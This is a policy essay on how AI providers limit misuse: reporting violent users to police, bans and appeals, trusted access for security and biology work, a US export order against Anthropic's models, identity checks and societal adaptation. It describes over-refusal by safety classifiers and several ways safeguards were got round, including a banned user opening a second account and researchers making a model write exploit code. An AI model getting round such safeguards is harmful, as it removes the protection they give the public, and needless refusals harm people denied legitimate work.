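On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13, CP24 (2026) reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Her posts included scenarios of gun violence that alarmed some staff, but the company decided they didn't show an imminent and credible risk, and it didn't contact the police. She later got around the ban by opening a second account, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT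 account* (2026).

OpenAI's system mostly worked as intended. Its software flagged the account, staff investigated, and the company closed it. But the ban made the user harder to track, because OpenAI didn't know that the new account belonged to someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported. The company promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to get better at catching banned users who return. Under its current criteria, staff can report a user who never mentions a target, weapon or date.

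According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI had defended its high threshold by saying that an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, agrees that there has to be some threshold, and in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) she calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Whether OpenAI's threshold was too high depends partly on how many other users had written similar things, which OpenAI could count but outsiders can't. If there were five, OpenAI should probably have reported them all, but the police could not have properly investigated 50,000.

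British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September. The claims are under California law, where courts have held since 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. Unlike a therapist, who knows each patient personally, OpenAI knows almost none of its users. However, the province alleges that OpenAI had flagged the account in this case and chosen not to tell the police. If that is right, the court will only have to decide what a company should do about a threat it has noticed, not whether it should notice every threat.

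The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC explains that companies decide for themselves when to report a user because no clear legal framework requires them to. A Canadian government bill, C-34, would partly change this. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, large chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis and reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or suicide. Some violations would carry fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

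The text published by the Parliament of Canada would have a new regulator issue guidelines on when a company should notify the national police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, this wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent. After the shooting, 620 CKRM reported that Laidlaw expected any legal standard to be close to OpenAI's, so the guidelines may turn out narrower than the wording suggests.

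The bill also states that companies don't have to search for harmful content proactively, though regulations may require them to block images of child sexual abuse. This protects privacy, but companies that don't search will have little to report. However, an opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and large fines would lead companies to monitor more and tell the police more than they need to. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the bill was still in committee in early December, and the committee will consider amendments in the new year.

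OpenAI has been voluntarily reporting more of its users. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those numbers. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

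One of OpenAI's referrals concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or sent a man to jail for things he would never have done. Investigators could judge this better if they had both sides of the conversation.

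### Privacy and freedom to ask

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, so monitoring these conversations intrudes more than monitoring public posts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, warns that making companies monitor and report private conversations would raise serious concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. It would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. Better design could make a chatbot less likely to encourage a user who is planning to kill someone, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the plan.

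Analysing conversations in aggregate can make monitoring less intrusive. Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, uses AI to summarise conversations without personal details and group similar conversations together. Analysts see a description of each group instead of the conversations, and the system hides groups with too few users. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, whose conversations had looked fairly ordinary individually. It also revealed harmless groups of conversations that other detectors had wrongly flagged, including some from people playing Dungeons & Dragons.

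But Clio protects privacy by hiding small groups, and a lone attacker may be the only person having that kind of conversation. Clio is therefore much better suited to finding scam networks than to finding somebody like the Tumbler Ridge killer. Anthropic also has to trace a suspicious group back to particular accounts before it can ban anyone, so the analysis isn't fully anonymous.

A company can also limit how long it keeps conversations. Deleted data can't leak or end up in a police file, but investigators can't use it to find a pattern that took months to develop. One compromise is to keep only suspicious material for longer. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. This protects most users, though those flagged by mistake lose some of that protection. Courts can override these limits. For several months in 2025, an American court required OpenAI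 to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

Warrants are a weaker safeguard than they appear because no judge approves the referrals that a company makes on its own initiative. American police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over what a user wrote, and the company can refuse some requests. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 government requests for content it received in the second half of 2025, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, but it made more referrals than that in three months. Outside review of a sample of referrals would help to make up for the lack of a judge's approval.

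Monitoring may also discourage people from asking legitimate questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney showed that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. Chatbot users may react less strongly to monitoring by a company than by a government, but that distinction is less reassuring each time a company reports someone to the police. Somebody with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. A narrow, published threshold for reporting should reduce this effect, because users would know what they could safely discuss.

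### Wrongful bans and unequal errors

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the six months before. Many of these bans were for reasons unrelated to dangerous behaviour, such as being in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service or breaking its commercial terms. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, or about 11 per cent. In the previous period they won 1,700 of 52,000, about 3 per cent, according to figures that No AI Lockout, a campaign against unfair bans, quotes from Anthropic.

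These numbers leave the true error rate very uncertain. If only the people who won their appeals had been wrongly banned, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that, since someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people also don't appeal, because they give up or never find the form. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of bans.

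An appeal also does little good if no person reads it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of people applying for security jobs. The recruiter believes that software wrongly flagged descriptions of authorised hacking as an attack, and that software also rejected the appeal. This is one person's unverified account, but a second automated check would be likely to repeat the kind of mistake it describes.

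Monitoring wrongly flags some people more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a fairly basic test but 26 per cent of those in an expert-level one. A service can therefore have a low average error rate and still be nearly useless to professional chemists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so better technology should help. Differences in language can cause similar errors. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software trained to detect offensive posts was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as other tweets.

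Providers could publish separate error rates for different languages and professions, which would show which users their safeguards burden most. They could also loosen the filters for chemists who verify their identity, though chemists would then have to give up some privacy to ask ordinary professional questions.

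## Restricting who may use a capability

Under access control, a provider or a government decides who may use a capability and on what terms. For example, a provider might let verified chemists past a filter that stops everyone else. The strictest form is to refuse everyone, as Anthropic does when its classifiers block requests for help with a nuclear weapon. In a staged release, a small group gets a model before the public does. Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the provider withholds from other customers. These schemes usually start with a know-your-customer check. Governments can also restrict access by country, which excludes people based on their location or nationality.

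### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea behind most of these schemes. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can let people use the model without letting them copy it, as they could if the weights were published. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Publishing only part of the information rarely works. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write. Users who found substitute code online could still use the full model, including to produce offensive text, and the rest couldn't use it even for harmless purposes.

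A developer that hosts its own model can restrict who uses a capability without removing it for everyone. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could turn away customers who want diagnoses instead of removing medical text from the training data. The model would then still be useful to a medical student. Shevlane calls such limits use controls. The developer also needs to stop people from getting around them by retraining the model or training a copy on its answers. It could, for example, limit how many questions each account can ask. These controls don't work on an open-weight model that people run themselves.

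One objection is that the developer gets to decide what everyone else may do. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do for shops that sell alcohol. Publishing the weights would let each person use the model but give them no say in how others use it, and people who already have power might benefit most. For example, an employee couldn't use an AI surveillance system on their boss even if the software were freely available.

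Wide availability of a capability is different from democratic control over it. Restricting who may use a capability relies on outside rules that are still mostly missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withdraw trusted access at their own discretion. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days, but the new request goes to the same company.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

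Nearly every restriction blocks some good uses too. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to estimate it. In a simplified version, let H be the total harm people do with a capability and B the total benefit others get from it. If a restriction prevents a share t of the harm and loses a share f of the benefit, then

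harm prevented / benefit lost = (H / B) × (t / f)

A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm. H / B is high when misuse is frequent or severe, and t / f is high when the restriction is well aimed.

Suppose that help with finding software flaws produces $1 billion in benefits and $100 million in harm each year. A filter that prevents 80 per cent of the harm but loses 20 per cent of the benefit would save $80 million and cost $200 million. If a trusted access scheme restored three-quarters of the lost benefit and let back in a tenth of the prevented harm, the filter would save $72 million and cost $50 million, which would make it worthwhile. If careless vetting let back in half of the prevented harm, the savings would fall to $40 million and the filter would again cost more than it saved.

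The same vetting could be far too loose for a more dangerous capability. If the expected harm were $10 billion, the filter alone would prevent $8 billion of it. If trusted access let a tenth of that harm back in, it would add $800 million in harm, much more than the $150 million in benefits it restored. More valuable restrictions therefore need stricter vetting for exceptions. Estimates of H for a pandemic are mostly guesswork, so the calculation is more useful for exposing a weak argument than for choosing a policy.

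Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that take effect later, such as catching fraudulent emails or punishing the sender, because by then people know more about what someone has done. They favour restricting a capability when those measures are inadequate, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. One of their examples is a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting, ran the program on an old laptop for a few hours and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

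A company could host such a program, block the most toxic results and let scientists who develop antidotes apply for an exemption. But the two researchers built theirs with publicly available software and data, so a capable attacker could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell think reducing the number of people able to do harm is still worthwhile. They also think controls on the chemicals, and on companies that make molecules to order, may matter more.

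A provider can also reduce the benefit users lose to refusals by offering them a weaker answer instead of none. When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 stop a request, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change to the filters that made this switch about 85 per cent less frequent for biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. This is a large gain for users, but whether the change was worthwhile also depends on how many dangerous requests the narrower filters let through.

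### Trusted access for security work

A request to find and exploit a flaw in a program can come from an attacker or from the program's owner, and the same answer would help either one. Trusted access lets the provider consider who is asking as well as what they ask.

In April 2026 Anthropic began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, by giving it to a small group of organisations that secure important software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this programme, Project Glasswing, gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that neither Anthropic nor, as far as Anthropic knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A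 hospital outside the group would benefit only if a member repaired software that the hospital used.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October. OpenAI's scheme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's scheme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two levels.

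| Level | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
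| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and access to specialised ones |

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside evidence of its competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. The firm must also state that it checks employees' backgrounds and controls the devices they use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level of access.

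Besides identity and skill, Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. This is sensible, since a state can misuse a hacking tool too, but it means a private company is judging governments.

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage at all three levels. An approved OpenAI customer must switch on the reduced refusals itself and may not resell its access. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, so that staff can review suspicious activity, but it exempts some organisations. OpenAI's approval doesn't by itself entitle a customer to have its data deleted immediately.

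Vetting applicants is easier than searching all users for the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, a detector that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 produced 1.2 million false alarms among ChatGPT's users. Suppose all 1,200 malicious users in that example applied for trusted access, along with 100,000 honest professionals. The same detector would catch 1,188 of the malicious users and wrongly flag 100 of the professionals, so 92 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reviewers could also check applicants' documents instead of guessing from a conversation.

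However, the 12 who got through would have better tools than before. Vetting can show that an applicant runs a genuine testing firm, but not that the owner of a particular computer agreed to a test. Anthropic has applicants from in-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It relies at least partly on applicants' own statements for this and for many of the security requirements.

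### Trusted access for biology

The biology schemes are mostly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to prove its identity and show that the proposed research fits the organisation's purpose. For example, a vaccine company could qualify for vaccine work. The organisation must regularly review who has access, name someone responsible for watching for insider threats, and give staff ways to report misconduct. If it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

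A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, specialises in biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations given access must do research with a clear public benefit and have good safety oversight and secure systems. At first only American companies and institutions could apply, but since September OpenAI has accepted eligible organisations worldwide. Vetted researchers can use Anthropic's strongest restricted model through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

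Requiring users to belong to an institution adds a second layer of supervision, since a university or company can notice odd behaviour that an AI provider would miss. This safeguard can still fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial and the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed nearly any test of identity, employer and legitimate purpose.

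Developers should therefore test what an approved user could do with the version of a model that has fewer safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that they don't do so consistently. Evaluations have mostly examined the version ordinary customers get, although removing safeguards can change the risk considerably. The first of the paper's five priorities is to assess the biological risk of trusted access.

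A full assessment would have to cover the users as well as the model. If each of 50,000 approved users had a one in a million chance per year of using the model to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 per cent a year, compared with 63 per cent for a million users. Vetting should reduce each user's chance, but trained biologists with good laboratories are better able to carry out an attack than the average user. A test on beginners using the public version would not measure either effect.

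### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was shutting off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

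Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but that would have missed foreigners living in the country and anyone abroad who routed their connection through an American server. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, would have taken time. Many people also use a model through another company's product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a business could break the rules if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. The firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

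The administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The letter gave no details. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

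Officials had some reason for caution, because without its safeguards Fable would have been one of the strongest hacking tools in the world. They had just learned of one way around those safeguards and could not be sure there wasn't a worse one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if its comparison was right, this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It is hard to see why the order restricted access by nationality, since it cut off a British hospital but would have let an American criminal keep access. The bypass was also irrelevant to Mythos, whose users already had permission to work with fewer safeguards.

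Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, reports that they included Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models could do similar work. They also argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while their adversaries advanced, and asked for an open, scientific process for assessing such risks. Some signatories sold security products and may have had a commercial interest, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

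Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The same is probably true of any standard that allows no bypasses, because testers nearly always find some way around a model's safeguards. A workable rule would have to judge each bypass by how much risk it adds. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for this.

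On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments included giving officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

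Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stopped harmless programming requests more often than before. The episode therefore ended with a restriction on what everyone could ask, without producing a way to separate American users from foreign ones.

The order was effective at stopping a developer, since Anthropic withdrew a public model worldwide within hours of receiving one letter. But the government had meant to restrict only some users, and the only control Anthropic could apply in time affected all of them.

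The order may also have made customers less willing to rely on hosted models. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck says that security managers around the world have become wary of AI services that can disappear from the market. If customers switch to running open-weight models themselves, access controls will no longer apply to them.

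### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

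A Chinese provider would therefore not have to check every user's nationality. It would need permission to put a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but someone in Singapore could still send questions to the model in China. This rule is much easier to enforce than the American order, because companies install large models abroad far less often than people use them. It also leaves the weights and the logs with the provider.

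With this exemption, the draft does little against misuse, since a foreign criminal could still use the hosted service. China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the draft is better suited to keeping technology from rivals. Even so, a foreign developer could train its own model on answers from the exempt interface. The government may still change the list before it takes effect.

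### What identity checks can and can't do

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how the company checks users' identities. A contractor, Persona, collects a photograph of a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may ask for a live selfie to compare with it. The check usually takes less than five minutes. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to consider an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train its models.

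The identity check links an account to a person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return and easier for the police to find an offender. It doesn't show what the person intends. It often wouldn't have helped with the June order either, because most American driving licences don't state the holder's nationality.

Criminals can also take over someone else's verified account, or pay someone to pass the check for them. Boko Haram's units already moved to new accounts when companies blocked the old ones. Anthropic's security scheme guards against theft by requiring approved users to use logins that a fake website can't capture. Under the scheme, the keys that let software use an account last at most seven days, and Anthropic plans to stop accepting them from 15 December. These measures don't help when the verified person cooperates with the criminal.

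Collecting identity documents exposes honest users to the risk that their documents will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained ID photographs from a contractor, affecting about 70,000 users who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Victims can't change their faces as they could a stolen password. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about how much sensitive identity data vendors are accumulating, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Prompt deletion would limit the damage, but Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* found no information on Anthropic's help page about how long Persona keeps the images.

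The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so they can't pass a check that requires it. Others can prove who they are but don't belong to a qualifying organisation. A talented hacker who works alone can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and have two certified testers. Such rules keep out impostors, but they favour established companies over newcomers who may be just as honest.

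Verified users also give up their anonymity. A woman planning to leave a violent husband, or a civil servant wondering whether to report corruption, may not want a record linking her passport to her questions. So it makes sense to ask for identification only where the capability is dangerous enough to justify it. Anthropic doesn't require it of everyone, but its page explains only in general terms when it will check. Anderljung and Hazell defend some secrecy about how a company detects misuse, because drivers who know where the speed cameras are will slow down only there. That is a good reason to hide the details of a filter, but a weaker one for not telling people which features will require a passport.

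Identity checks can help users whose accounts software has flagged by mistake. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would let some people with flagged accounts prove who they were as part of an appeal, instead of simply suspending them. But Anthropic may also ban a user if the check shows that they are under 18 or opened the account in a country it doesn't serve.

### Credentials that reveal only what is needed

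A provider often doesn't need a customer's name, only one fact about them, such as whether they are an adult. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes an option in which software estimates a user's age from a selfie. The user still has to show their face, and the estimate can be wrong, but they don't have to provide an identity document, address or passport number.

Cryptography can let people prove they are qualified to use a capability without identifying themselves to the AI provider. Suppose a university checks a chemist's identity in person and stores on her phone a digitally signed statement that she works there as a chemist. When an AI provider asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid statement without revealing her name or the statement itself. The provider can check the proof with a key that the university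 has published, and learns only that she is a chemist at an institution it trusts.

The phone can also combine a secret number with the provider's name to create a code. The code is the same each time she visits that provider but different for every other provider, so two companies can't use it to combine their records. If a provider bans her, it can refuse the code when she tries to open another account. This would have made it harder for the Tumbler Ridge killer to return to ChatGPT under a second account, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed to know every user's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), in which a credential would prove only that an account belongs to a real person, and each person could get only one from each issuer.

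European Union law requires member states to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallet must let people disclose single facts about themselves. But Anthropic currently accepts only physical documents, which reveal everything printed on them, and not digital or mobile IDs. It may have good reason to worry about forgeries, though a well-designed digital signature is harder to forge than a photograph of a card.

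These credentials don't prevent theft, and secrecy makes some abuses harder to notice. A chemist could sell access to her phone, and the provider would see only a valid proof. Issuers would have to be trustworthy, because a corrupt college could certify a thousand fake chemists. Providers would need a way to stop accepting an issuer or cancel a credential, and they would still need to monitor what approved users do.

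The hardest case is an anonymous user who seems to be planning a murder. The provider can close the account, but it has no name to give the police. One solution is to let the issuer match the code to a person if a court orders it, which would restore much of the deterrent. The issuer would then have to keep a record that could identify every user, and protect it at least as well as the passport photographs it replaced.

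## Protecting society after a capability has spread

Identity checks no longer limit who can use a capability once anyone can download a model that has it. Governments can try to prevent that indefinitely, or they can use the time before it happens to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

### The case for lasting denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues in detail for nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. It recommends letting a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it could cause a catastrophe and attackers have the advantage. The paper argues that attackers have the advantage with engineered germs and in attacks on power and water systems.

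A germ multiplies, so the damage grows while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. In power and water systems, an attacker needs only one unrepaired software flaw, and known flaws can go unrepaired for years. The operator may be unable to stop the plant for an update, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with the old version.

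Hendrycks and his co-authors would guard chips, weights and models. Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could check their location and switch off if smuggled abroad. Developers would protect their weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who wanted to publish them. They don't expect this to stop the most capable states, and think that trying to do so would cripple the industry. Models would have safeguards against misuse.

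The best evidence that advocates of denial have is that bitter enemies have cooperated on it before. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear materials from other groups, and after the Soviet collapse the United States helped pay to secure the weapons and materials left in Russia. China has as much reason as the United States to fear a terrorist with a deadly germ. Denial is also easier to reverse than release, since a government can relax a restriction later but nobody can recall published model weights.

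Toner accepts the danger but opposes trying to deny access indefinitely, since denial would become more invasive and less effective as each capability got cheaper. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in effect that controlling computing power is worthwhile because it correlates at over 95 per cent with a model's performance on standard tests. But a model's performance can depend heavily on computing power even as the amount needed for any one ability falls.

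Part of the dispute is about how long to deny access to a capability. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Toner has few objections to such a delay. These supporters often worry about AI taking control at least as much as about terrorists, but find terrorists easier to mention in public.

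### The adaptation buffer

Toner wants governments to prepare for attacks during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. They could help power and water companies rework their security, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and build capacity to make vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as examples and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

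The buffer can also start before the capability exists, if people see it coming. If f is the date by which they clearly foresee it, w the date it becomes widely available and d the time that protection takes to put in place, the protection will be ready if

d ≤ w − f

Limited restrictions make w later. Toner likes the current pattern, in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting makes f earlier, as do trials of how much a model helps beginners. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help beginners make known pathogens. Her judgment may have been premature, since the laboratory trial from that summer found no clear benefit for beginners, but preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late.

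Recent buffers have been short. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was only four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. A new American policy on DNA orders, described below, takes 340 days, or about 11 months, to come fully into force. If officials had started such a policy when a capability first appeared, and an open model had followed four to seven months later, the policy would have taken full effect four to seven months too late, whereas a year's warning would have been enough.

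Such warning is sometimes possible. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a prediction from early 2025 that scores on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80 per cent, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93. But predicting when a novice will manage to make a virus is harder than extrapolating test scores. The experts who forecast the results of the laboratory trial expected far more success than anyone achieved.

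Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Power companies may find it very hard to change their security practices, or several new threats may arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. In that case Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances". Toner claims only that preparation is a better use of effort than clamping down on access. A short buffer gives little reason to rely on denial instead, because the buffer ends when denial fails.

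### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, provides a way to look for protective measures by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Licensing and access control act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, once the capability has already spread. The division is similar to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

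The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal a weapon design and sell it to a foreign state. The company can act at three points:

- It can help to avoid the attack by keeping staff names and contact details off the internet.
- It can defend against the emails by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and requiring a second person's approval to open sensitive files.
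- It can prepare a remedy by storing some false designs among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what was stolen.

The expected damage from criminal attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss per success. With 1,000 attempts, a 1 per cent success rate and a loss of $500,000 per success, that is $5 million. Halving all three factors would cut the damage to $625,000, so three measures that each halve one factor can do as much as a single measure that stops seven attacks in eight.

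AI makes repeated attempts easier, however. A criminal who finds fewer addresses can write more emails to each one, which would cancel much of the benefit of hiding the others. Requiring a second person's approval works just as well no matter how easy the emails are to write. Remedies such as a compensation fund are of limited use when the harm is mass death, because they can't reverse it.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They don't claim that their examples would work. They also warn that knowing the right response may not be enough, since societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

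### Resilience when experts disagree

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and doubt that it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. But they don't ask policymakers to share that view. They think experts will keep disagreeing, and that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely such a superintelligence is. They therefore want governments to prefer measures that would help regardless of who is right, such as early warning systems, technical experts in government, protection for whistleblowers and rewards for software companies that use AI to find flaws in their own products.

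One argument against nonproliferation is that it creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw exposes all their customers, as when computer worms spread through the world's many Windows machines in the 2000s. A society that relies on restricting access to models also has few other defenses if someone leaks one.

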